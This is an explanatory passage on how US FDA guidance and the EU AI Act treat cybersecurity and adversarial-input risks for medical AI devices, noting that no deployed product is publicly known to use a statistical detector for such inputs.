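In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that could be vulnerable to cyberattack to plan for vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the devices' software components. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how makers can meet these requirements. Its nonbinding recommendations cover authentication, cryptography, data integrity and the logging of security events.

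The FDA addressed AI more specifically in draft guidance published in January 2025. According to the security company Blue Goat Cyber, the draft gives seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect, including evasion, the type of attack that uses adversarial inputs. The FDA also asks makers to describe any quality-control criteria or algorithms for input data, which would presumably include any statistical detector. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026.

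FDA reviewers seem to be asking more about AI security. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in such questions, even for products that do not connect to the internet. Its examples include data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, but not adversarial inputs.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. It does not require these measures to be statistical. Many medical AI products will count as high-risk, but in June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI embedded in products until 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

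The AI Act's requirements for medical devices could still change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed on a way to limit them where EU medical device law has similar requirements, but had not announced the details by May. Medical device law already requires protection against unauthorised access, but does not specifically mention adversarial inputs.

As of late 2026, no medical AI product in use is publicly known to have a statistical detector for adversarial inputs. Some may have undisclosed detectors, since companies do not always publish their security measures. The closest known practice is monitoring clinical AI for drift and unusual results, as a Dutch hospital did when it used control charts for its radiotherapy software.
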